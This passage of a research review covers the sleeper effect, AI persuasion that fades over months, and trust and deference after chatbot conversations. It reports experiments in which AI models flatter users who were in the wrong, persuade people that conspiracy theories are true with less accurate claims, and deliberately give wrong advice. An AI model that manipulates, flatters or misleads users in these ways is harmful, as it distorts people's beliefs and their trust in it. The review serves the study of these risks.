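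The results on order favour differential decay, but not decisively. As Pratkanis and colleagues acknowledge, a supporter of dissociation could argue that a cue which arrives late is linked to the message more weakly and so separates from it more easily. Under both theories, a warning before an AI conversation should protect people for longer than a correction after it.

In these experiments, the procedure that produced the sleeper effect had people rate the source's trustworthiness immediately before giving their opinion. When the researchers added this rating in their fourteenth experiment, even messages from highly credible sources had little immediate effect. The researchers suggest that the rating drew attention to the attempt to persuade. Asking people how much they trust a chatbot before asking about the topic could therefore lower the score for the target attitude.

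### How large the effect is

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 datasets from 24 reports. Agreement among people who had received a discounting cue rose over time by an average of 0.08 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.13). Agreement among people who had read no message also rose by 0.08, so there was no absolute sleeper effect overall. There was a relative sleeper effect, because agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21.

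Results differed widely between experiments. When the cue came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about what they read, agreement rose by about 0.25. The elaboration likelihood model predicts this, because the effect of careful thought outlasts that of a simple cue. When the cue came first, agreement barely changed, however motivated the readers were. The length of the delay made no reliable difference.

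This support comes mostly from one article. Ten data sets combined a late cue with a topic that mattered directly to the readers, and eight of them used the same article against the four-day week. Two experiments with other materials had similar results, but both were small. In Mazursky and Schul (1988), people read about a new car and then learned that the information was unreliable. Agreement rose by 0.59 among those told to imagine driving the car and think about the arguments, and fell by 0.26 among those not given these instructions. Priester and colleagues (1999) found a rise of 0.61 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 1.34) among people who generally enjoy thinking and a fall of 0.17 among those who don't.

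The kind of cue also mattered. The average rise was 0.22 for disclaimers that called the message false and 0.02 for distrusted sources. Every disclaimer came after the message, so part of this gap reflects the order. But when a distrusted source was named after the message, the rise was still only 0.09 and not statistically significant. The statement "an AI wrote this" describes a source, so it belongs with the cues that produced the smaller rise.

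### When a trusted source outlasts its weak arguments

The sleeper effect can also work in reverse, when people trust the source but reject its arguments, then forget that the arguments were weak. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, tested this with an invented student party. Its strong arguments included promises such as better pay for students with campus jobs. Its weak ones included spending unused tuition fees on banquets for the student government. The candidates were either experienced students of law and politics or part-time students who had not chosen a subject.

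In the first experiment, 215 students read a mismatched pair of advertisements that combined either strong arguments with unimpressive candidates or weak arguments with credible candidates. Their opinions of the party started close to neutral on a scale from −5 to +5. The students then answered questions about either the candidates or the policies, recalled what they could about the same subject, and rated the party again about 45 minutes later.

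Students' opinions shifted according to whether questions had focused their attention on the candidates or the policies. Among students who had read weak arguments from credible candidates, opinion rose by 0.40 points after questions about the candidates and fell by 0.26 after questions about the policies. Among those who had read strong arguments from unimpressive candidates, opinion rose by 0.55 points after questions about the policies and fell by 0.53 after questions about the candidates.

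A second experiment, with 74 students, directed their attention while they read. Students who had studied the credible candidates' advertisement twice moved 0.50 points towards the party despite its weak arguments, and later recalled an average of 1.6 of the four arguments. Students who had concentrated on the arguments moved 0.46 points away from the party and recalled 2.7. A third experiment extended the delay to two weeks and used a different topic, and the researchers report the same pattern. The shifts are small, as an increase of 0.40 is about 0.15 standard deviations of the opinion ratings.

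Albarracín gave the Illinois News Bureau the example of a trusted brand with a weak product. People try the product and don't buy it, but later forget the details and think better of it. A well-regarded AI assistant could benefit in the same way. A user might find its case for an investment unconvincing, forget why, and remember only that the assistant is usually right. For widely trusted assistants, this reverse effect may be a more realistic concern than the classic sleeper effect, which requires users to distrust the source.

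*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, hints that memory of a conversation can matter more than memory of its content. Participants discussed free trade or legal kidney markets with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and the author measured their attitudes again after one, seven and eighteen weeks. By the seventh week, only arguments told as stories still had an effect, although some change across all the arguments combined remained at eighteen weeks. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, while accurate memory of the argument made no difference. This is a correlation, and people may remember a conversation more vividly because it changed their minds. The thesis also did not vary how credible the chatbot seemed, so it does not directly test the reverse sleeper effect.

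In the student-party experiments, the questions about the candidates covered their experience, trustworthiness and credibility, much like the questions a researcher would ask about a chatbot. If answering such questions shifts opinion 45 minutes later, a trust questionnaire in a chatbot study could alter the delayed effect the study is trying to measure.

### Whether an AI label works as a discounting cue

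The classic sleeper effect can occur with AI only if something about the AI makes people reject an otherwise convincing message. The obvious reason would be knowing that an AI wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

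The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Support rose by 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0) and by 1.0 point less than with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). About 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed that an AI was the author, so most had noticed it. Even at the lower end of the first interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect, but Gruder's second condition requires the cue to remove all of it.

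The label described the AI as an expert, so it may have given the message authority as well as raising doubts about it. A label that didn't call the AI an expert might weaken the message more. Older participants moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human label, but most of the effect remained. The data are from July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

Conversations give a similar result. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which argued against it. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points and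 in the other beliefs by about 6, whichever label people were given. Only 45% of the "expert" group later described their partner as human, and 21% mentioned that it might have been an AI, which makes the comparison less clear. However, people who thought they were talking to a person changed their beliefs about as much as the rest.

Both studies described the AI neutrally or favourably. People might discount its message more if they learned that a political campaign had paid for the chatbot or that it had invented its figures. Boissin told Dolan that the team plans to test an AI presented as an adversary or as an untrustworthy source.

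The sleeper effect appeared in experiments where people thought about a message's arguments before they saw a disclaimer. The closest equivalent with AI would be a correction that follows a conversation. Suppose a user has a long, engaging talk with a chatbot about a vaccine and then reads a fact-check showing that several of the chatbot's claims were false. The user may dismiss the chatbot's case that evening but find it more plausible a month later, when the correction has faded. Evidence from Pratkanis and colleagues suggests that this delayed persuasion would be less likely if a warning came before the conversation.

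### Delayed results from AI experiments

Several studies have followed people for weeks or months after a conversation with an AI. Of those discussed here, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. AI models and human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, argued for one of ten British policy positions in text chats. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same positions five to ten months after their conversations.

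Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%, although the researchers had reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster. Its long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think of counterarguments, and opinions formed with little scrutiny tend not to last. A separate experiment on donations to charity found no lasting effect from either AI or human persuaders after four and a half months.

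Some AI persuasion lasts better. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talk to GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. The shorter delay may explain part of the contrast. The subject may too, because people probably meet new arguments about government policy more often than about a particular conspiracy theory.

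None of this shows a sleeper effect, and the decay in the 2026 study is not evidence against one either. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, so they supplied no discounting cue. The message's influence faded, but there was no opposing influence that could fade faster, as the differential decay account requires. The conversations had also moved people by almost 13 points at the start, so little persuasion was left to appear later.

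An average could still hide a sleeper effect in a minority. In a hypothetical study, 80% of participants accept the AI's arguments and move 15 points, while 20% suspect a machine and do not move. Ten months later, the first group retains 2 points and the suspicious group has risen to 3. The overall effect has dropped from 12 points to 2.2, which looks like ordinary decay. Comparing participants by how suspicious they were would not show whether suspicion caused the delayed rise, because suspicious people may differ from others in many ways. Researchers would have to assign the cue at random and measure opinion both immediately and later. Gallegos and colleagues assigned a label at random but measured opinion only on the day, and the 2026 study had a long follow-up but did not include a label.

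Everyday chatbot use also differs from the laboratory experiments that found a sleeper effect, in ways that should weaken it. People usually know from the start that they are talking to an AI, and the AI's name stays on the screen, much as Weber named the source 22 times. Someone who uses the same assistant every day is also reminded of the source each time they open it, as Kelman and Hovland's participants were before their second rating. The effect should be more likely when someone reads a persuasive post or talks to an unidentified account and learns only afterwards that the source was an AI.

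A delayed rise in persuasion could not exceed what remained of the message's influence. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a little over 3 points of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If a cue to distrust the message had at first cancelled the whole effect and then stopped working entirely, opinion would have risen by about 3 points over that month, roughly a third of the shift that the standard test measures when people accept the message immediately.

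## Single-conversation experiments that also measured views of the AI

The follow-ups that show AI persuasion fading over weeks or months mostly measured the target attitude. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers also asked people about the AI right after the conversation, including how much they trusted it, how strong its arguments were and whether they would use it again. The results show whether views of the AI change along with the targeted belief.

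### Trust after arguments for and against a conspiracy theory

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated its truth from 0 to 100, and the analysis covers those who answered between 25 and 75. GPT-4o then tried to persuade a random half of them that the theory was true and the other half that it was false. Before and after the conversation, participants also rated the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7.

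In the first experiment, 1,092 participants talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for it (95% confidence interval 12.3 to 15.1) and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it (10.2 to 14.2). The two effects did not differ reliably in size. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but it rose slightly more when the model argued for the theory (0.51 points) than when it argued against it (0.37 points), a difference of about 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.006). A standard evaluation would have scored the model as equally influential in both directions and missed this difference in trust.

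Participants also rated the conversation itself, and here the gaps were larger.

| Rating | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 | 0.33 |
| Amount of new information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 | 0.37 |
| Adversarial (−2) to collaborative (2) | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Unbiased (−2) to biased (2) | 0.14 | 0.19 | −0.05 |

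People probably learn more from one conversation about the model they used than about AI in general, which may be why general trust moved less than these ratings. The researchers suggest that the model seemed more collaborative when it argued for the theory because participants had chosen theories they found partly credible. The model therefore affirmed their judgement in one group and challenged it in the other. Participants rated the two models as about equally biased, so asking only about bias would have missed the difference.

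The second experiment repeated the test with the standard GPT-4o and 814 new participants. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. Trust again rose more when the model argued for the theory, by 0.09 standard deviations. That difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), but it matches the first experiment's result in direction and size. Participants also gave the model higher ratings for argument strength, new information and collaborativeness when it argued for the theory.

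In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by 4.8 points, while arguing against one lowered it by 11.2. Trust in the model rose in both groups, and still rose slightly more when it argued for the theory, even though those arguments changed beliefs less. The gain in trust therefore cannot be explained only by how far people changed their minds.

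An automated fact-checker scored the models' claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). In the first experiment, the average was 70 when the model argued for the theory and 79 when it argued against it. In the second, the averages were 77 and 89. In both experiments, trust rose more after the less accurate conversations, so it was not calibrated to accuracy. In the third experiment, the two sides were about equally accurate (90 and 91), which suggests that falsehoods were not necessary for the extra trust. A model can also mislead by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

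Participants who had heard the case for a theory then read that the AI might have misled them, and talked to a second AI that corrected its false claims. This lowered their belief by 17.7 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 14.6 points in the second, to 3.2 below. The researchers describe measuring belief a third time after this correction, but not trust. People might have trusted AI less after learning that one model had deceived them, or more because another had corrected it. A third trust rating would have shown which, and whether the correction removed the trust that the misleading conversation had created.

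### Why a rise in trust needs a neutral conversation for comparison

Everyone in the experiments talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, so these results can't show whether either kind of persuasion itself increased trust in AI. Trust might rise after any fluent and attentive chat, especially among people who rarely use AI, or people might answer more favourably the second time they are asked. The table compares the changes in the first experiment with three hypothetical results for a neutral chat.

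| Rise in trust after a neutral chat (invented) | Effect of arguing for the theory | Effect of arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.31 | +0.17 |
| 0.44 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| 0.60 | −0.09 | −0.23 |

Both kinds of persuasion increase trust in the top row but reduce it in the bottom row, where the apparent gains come entirely from having talked to an AI. The two groups differ by 0.14 in every row, and random assignment lets researchers attribute only that difference to the side the model argued.

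Some experiments include a neutral chat but don't measure trust again afterwards. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) assigned 203 people to talk with a model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs, while others heard arguments against a conspiracy theory they believed. The methods section describes a nearly identical trust question, but only before the conversation. Repeating it afterwards would have added only one question and allowed a comparison of how trust changed in the two groups.

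*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which participants rated their general trust in AI before and after a model tried to change their views. The control group also had a persuasive conversation and differed only in receiving no warning about AI persuasion. This design can show whether a warning changes trust, but it can't separate the effect of persuasion on trust from the effect of chatting with an AI.

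### Affirming people who may be in the wrong

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how it affects people who ask for advice about a conflict with someone else. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. In two other experiments, people imagined being in a conflict where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a single AI reply.

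Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first reported two of the experiments, with 1,604 people, in a preprint of the same title. The published version adds the third, which varied whether people thought a human or an AI had replied, for a total of 2,405 people. The table gives the published differences between the affirming and disapproving replies on 7-point scales. Trust in capability is confidence that the adviser is competent, and trust in integrity is confidence that it is honest and well-meaning.

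| Outcome | Imagined conflict, writing style varied | Imagined conflict, human or AI label varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

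All of these differences are statistically significant. The effects on judgement were much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they had already made up their minds, but the effects on trust shrank less. In the live chat, the gap in trust was almost as large as the gap in willingness to repair the relationship.

The messages participants wrote to the other person support the finding on repair, and they are harder to dismiss than ratings. Of the participants who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming replies. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

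These experiments also lacked a neutral condition. Participants rated their trust only at the end, so the gap could mean that flattery raised trust, criticism lowered it, or both. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as approval. A chat about an unrelated subject would avoid this problem, but people might then judge the model on other grounds.

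Disapproval may be the more unusual treatment. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When the online community had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models still sided with that person 51% of the time. The affirming model in the live chat endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, so the trust gap may partly measure how much trust a company would lose by making its assistant more critical.

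#### Trust without influence, and influence without trust

The experiment with human and AI labels tests whether trust in a source matters for persuasion. Everyone read AI-written replies, but some people were told a human had written them. They rated the adviser 0.56 points higher on capability and 1.09 points higher on integrity than those told it was an AI did, and were more likely to want to return to it. But the label had no detectable effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. Gallegos and colleagues had already found that an AI label does little to reduce persuasion on policy, and this experiment adds that this can be true even when the label considerably reduces trust.

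This counts against a simple argument for measuring trust, that people who trust a source less are always less influenced by it. But in the same experiment, affirming replies had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, raising their belief that they were right by a further 0.72 points. However, the researchers did not assign perceptions of objectivity at random, so people who already thought they were right may have seen agreement as objective.

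A rating of how likely someone is to return is also only a stated intention. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to measuring behaviour. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 500 people picked the one they most wanted to continue talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were more likely than people who chose another AI to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say it gave the most objective advice.

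### Warmth as a cause and warmth as an impression

An AI that agrees with people may also seem friendlier, so the sycophancy results do not show whether warmth itself builds trust. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) varied the model's warmth while keeping its arguments the same. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

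The assistant's tone was either neutral or warm, with the warm version adding greetings, praise for the question and emojis. The assistant also either explained its points in general terms or related them to the participant's work, studies or hobbies ("contextualisation"). Combining the two gave four versions, each with 100 to 103 participants.

People rated the warm assistants as warmer, but neither warmth nor contextualisation had a significant effect on emotional trust in the assistant or trust in its competence. Used alone, each made the assistant less persuasive, reducing the shift away from the experts by about 7 points on the 100-point scale. The version that combined them was about as persuasive as the plain one. The researchers suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, and that personal references may have fitted a warm assistant better than a neutral one,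 but they did not test either explanation.

Finding no effect on trust is weak evidence against a small effect. By a standard calculation, comparing two groups of 100 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The trust gap in the conspiracy experiments was 0.10 standard deviations, and detecting a gap that small would take nearly 1,600 people per group if researchers had no earlier ratings to adjust for. The neutral assistants also scored 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, above the midpoint, which left less room for greetings and emojis to matter. However, the plain assistant had the highest average for trust in competence (5.09, against 4.79 to 4.87 for the others), so the averages gave no hint of the expected benefit.

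In one of their experiments on imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also wrote the replies in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no overall effect on trust, quality ratings or judgements of the conflict. The one exception was that the warm style reduced the extra trust in integrity that people gave to affirming replies. On the usual reading of the regression, affirmation raised this kind of trust by 0.61 points in the machine-like style and by almost nothing in the warm one. Warmth may have made the agreement look like flattery, though the result is only just statistically significant.

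These results contrast with research that measures warmth by asking people for their impressions. Yazan and colleagues cite studies in which perceived warmth strongly predicted trust in AI and was associated with larger donations to a persuasive chatbot. In the conspiracy experiments, the model that people found more collaborative also gained more trust. But a person may call an assistant warm because it agreed with them or because they already trust it. Agreement could then raise both ratings without friendliness itself increasing trust.

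*Just the Facts* reports similar evidence for the target attitude. When Costello and colleagues presented the conversation as a debate, the model reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much as it did in the usual friendlier exchange. Only telling the model to persuade without facts or evidence substantially weakened the effect. Larger reductions in belief were also more closely associated with factual argument than with rapport. These findings don't rule out an effect of warmth that develops over many conversations, and emojis and a compliment are only a small part of what people mean by a warm relationship.

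### Trust in AI after election conversations

Larger studies of voters found that trust in AI was almost the same whichever candidate the model argued for. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the supplement, they report trust in AI as a secondary outcome, adjusted for trust before the conversation.

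| Country | Participants | Difference in trust between the two sides, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,305 | 0.2 | −1.1 to 1.5 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 0.0 | −2.4 to 2.4 |
| Poland | 2,118 | −1.6 | −4.7 to 1.5 |

The American result is precise. By a rough calculation from the published regression, a difference of 1.5 points is about 0.05 standard deviations, half the gap in the conspiracy experiments. But the result compares a model supporting Kamala Harris with one supporting Donald Trump, and each talked to supporters of both candidates. If people trusted AI 2 points more when it backed their candidate and 2 points less when it backed the opponent, then with equal numbers of supporters on each side, average trust would be the same for both models. To test whether agreement builds trust, researchers would have to compare people whose candidate the model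 supported with people whose candidate it opposed. The data should allow this comparison, but the supplement's trust tables do not include it.

In Canada and Poland, some models were told to avoid facts and evidence. This cut persuasion by about half in Canada and by more in Poland. For example, support for Mark Carney rose by 4.6 points after the usual conversations with a model that backed him, but by 2.0 points when the model was told to avoid facts. Trust in AI did not differ significantly between the two kinds of conversation in either country, though the Polish estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of several points. The third conspiracy experiment also found a large change in persuasion without a matching change in trust.

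The studies also measured trust in different things. Costello and colleagues asked about AI technologies in general, while Cheng and colleagues asked about the adviser that people had just used. A single conversation should affect ratings of that adviser more than ratings of AI in general, which may partly explain why the sycophancy experiments found larger differences. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) measured several kinds of trust separately, with questions on whether chatbots give reliable information, whether the person would use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions, and whether politicians should consult AI. Someone could reasonably answer yes to the first two and no to the third.

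### Effects on beliefs that nobody discussed

A conversation can also change beliefs it did not cover, an effect called spillover. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues measured participants' general conspiracy belief on a 15-item scale before and after the conversation. Scores rose when the model had argued for a single theory and fell when it had argued against one. The changes were small with the standard GPT-4o.

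The lack of a neutral chat for comparison matters less here because the scores moved in opposite directions. If talking to an AI made everyone more suspicious, that could explain the rise but not the fall, so at least one of the two conversations must have changed general beliefs in the direction it argued. Some of this change may reflect overlap between the specific theory and the general beliefs measured. A person newly convinced that a government staged an attack has good reason to agree that governments hide harmful acts against their own citizens, even if they judge other theories as they did before.

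*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested spillover to events that had not yet happened. Within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, the researchers had a Google model argue against conspiracy theories about it, and they did the same after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some control participants discussed cats and dogs with the model, and others read a list of facts about the event. Compared with the chat about pets, the debunking conversations reduced belief in people's own theories by 7.0 points after the Trump attempt and by 7.5 after the Kirk killing.

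Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempting to assassinate him. The researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about this second incident. Those who had heard the debunking arguments had 0.52 times the control groups' odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.84). If half the control participants held this view, about 34% of the debunking group would. The debunking group's odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people were lower by a similar amount.

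The Kirk follow-up was larger, with 872 people, and the researchers preregistered its analysis. About a month after the conversations, they asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Conspiracy belief about the shooting was only 0.5 points lower in the debunking group, with an interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 higher. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, which was barely statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the survey, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

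A separate analysis found that people whose belief about Kirk fell more during the experiment were less inclined to believe conspiracy theories a month later. About 12% of the immediate change appeared in their beliefs about the church shooting and 19% in their beliefs about other popular theories. The researchers consider this only suggestive, because people who change their minds easily may differ from others in ways that also affect later beliefs. Together, the two follow-ups make some spillover plausible, but the better-designed one supports it less strongly.

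Lin and colleagues found a more immediate spillover in two of their three elections. In Canada, people who had talked to the model supporting Carney felt 2.2 points warmer towards his Liberal Party than those who had talked to the model supporting his opponent. The corresponding difference for the Conservatives was 3.9 points. In Poland, feelings towards each candidate's voters differed by about 5 points depending on which candidate the model had supported. In the United States, the conversations had no reliable effect on feelings towards either party. They also changed candidate preferences by only about 3 points, compared with about 10 in the other two countries, so a proportionate spillover would have been around 1 point and hard to detect.

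Conversations can also change trust in other sources. After the Kirk killing, the debunking conversations raised trust in the official explanation by 5.1 points compared with the chat about pets (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 8.0). They had no reliable effect after the Trump assassination attempt, when officials had little explanation to offer. A model could therefore affect how people respond to later news by making them more or less willing to believe the authorities, even if their trust in AI doesn't change.

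### From a trust rating to a later decision

The follow-ups after the Trump and Kirk conversations measured beliefs, and the methods list trust in AI only among the opening questions. Lin and colleagues also recontacted their American participants more than a month later and found that slightly more than a third of the change in candidate preference remained. They analyzed whether changes persisted in candidate preference, voting likelihood and vote choice, but not in trust.

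If the trust gap in the conspiracy experiments faded at the same rate, it would shrink from 0.10 standard deviations to about 0.03. Detecting a gap that small would take roughly 14,000 people per group, or about 4,000 if earlier ratings predicted later ones as well as they did in the American election study. Earlier ratings would predict less well after a month, so the real number would lie between the two. Trust might also last longer than opinions about a topic, or disappear after the next unhelpful answer. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities with a single conversation, which is why others have run longer trials, such as one in which people used a sycophantic AI for three weeks.

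Stated trust may also not affect what people do. In the flood-barrier experiment, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. This proportion did not differ reliably between the four versions, even though warmth and contextualisation had changed how much confidence people lost in the experts. A shift of several points on a confidence scale may not be enough to change a yes-or-no decision.

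People who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to follow its advice. But Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after the decision, so participants may have rated the assistant as competent because they had just sided with it. Repeated-advice experiments can avoid this problem by offering new advice after participants rate their trust.

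## Repeated-advice experiments on whether people defer again

Researchers test whether people defer to an assistant by giving them more advice and observing how they use it. Psychologists ran similar experiments with human advisers long before chatbots existed.

### The judge-advisor design

In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the judge) answers a question, receives advice and answers again. The first answer lets researchers tell people who followed the advice from people who already agreed with it. If the same advisor helps with several questions, researchers can also see whether good or bad advice early on changes how people treat later advice.

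When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between the first answer and the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a river is 400 km long, an assistant says 600 km, and the person settles on 550 km. The weight of advice is (550 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 0.75. Ignoring the advice scores 0, and adopting it fully scores 1. The formula is undefined when the advice matches the first answer, because the denominator is zero. A high score can be good or bad. If the river is really 420 km long, the advice made this person's answer worse. People with calibrated trust would give more weight to a reliable assistant than to an unreliable one.

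Researchers who replaced the human adviser with a computer got mixed results. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people wrongly avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's, which they called algorithm appreciation. The advice in such experiments was usually a number, a choice or a fixed explanation, whereas a chatbot can also defend its answer when the user objects.

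### Wrong advice with and without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, added conversation to this design. Psychology students first answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether a helium balloon in an accelerating car moves forwards (the correct answer) or backwards, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They got only about half of the questions right. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for about a minute each, and answered those five again. The instructions called the model "an advisor" and warned that it might not always be correct.

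In the first four conversations, the assistant built a track record by arguing for the right answer in all four, two or none, depending on the student's group. The fifth conversation covered a question the student felt unsure about. The assistant always disagreed with the student's answer and was right about half the time in every group. Because the new advice was about equally accurate across groups, differences in how much students deferred to it show the effect of the track record.

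In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, another 128 students did not. At the end, students rated how often the assistant had been wrong, from 1 (rarely) to 7 (very often).

| Assistant's first four answers | Followed its fifth answer, with feedback | Followed its fifth answer, no feedback | Rated how often it was wrong, with feedback | Rated how often it was wrong, no feedback |
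|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% | 5.6 | 4.0 |

In the first experiment, which gave students feedback, they followed the always-right assistant 34 points more than the always-wrong one (p = 0.005). The half-right assistant did not differ reliably from either. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. But the groups were small, and by a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the always-right and always-wrong assistants runs from about −12 to +14 points. This rules out a gap as large as the one in the first experiment, but not a modest one.

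Even with feedback, 61% of students followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. Part of this reflects how unsure they were of their answers. The researchers assumed that a student with 20% confidence in an answer would switch by chance (1 − 0.2)/2 of the time, or 40%, and the average chance rate across all students was also about 40%. Students still followed the always-wrong assistant more often than that.

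An assistant's good record also made students easier to mislead. In the first experiment, the assistant that had always been right gave 24 students a false answer in the fifth conversation, and 96% of them adopted it.

Feedback showed students that the assistant was wrong but did not help them work out why. Those with the always-wrong assistant thought it about as likely that the assistant had made errors (5.7 out of 7) as that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9), which was the true explanation.

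### Random assignment and one-line hints

Jones and colleagues ran the first two experiments at different times, so the two groups of students might have differed in motivation or in their attitudes to AI. In a third experiment, with 420 students, they assigned feedback at random. To make the assistant's task harder, they also changed the fifth question to the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. About half the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from an AI assistant that named an answer without giving reasons.

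| Type of advice | Followed the false fifth answer, assistant previously always right | Followed the false fifth answer, assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The assistant's record again mattered only when students got feedback. Without feedback, they followed the always-wrong assistant slightly more often than the always-right one, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

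Two-option answers do not give a weight of advice directly, but the confidence ratings allow a rough estimate on a scale from −100 (complete confidence in the student's own answer) to +100 (complete confidence in the assistant's). In the second experiment, the average student started the fifth conversation at −23 and moved about 90 of the possible 123 points, which gives a weight of about 0.7. In the third, students who talked to the assistant without feedback started at −95 and moved about 77 of 195 points, or 0.4. Confidence reduced deference considerably, but these students still moved a long way towards a false answer after starting out almost certain of the true one.

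The hints help distinguish two explanations for why a good record increases deference. Students might come to trust a conversational partner much as they would a person. Or they might learn how well the assistant's choice predicts the right answer, as they could with any signal, which Jones and colleagues call cue validity. If cue validity is the explanation, a good record should also increase deference to a bare hint, and it did.

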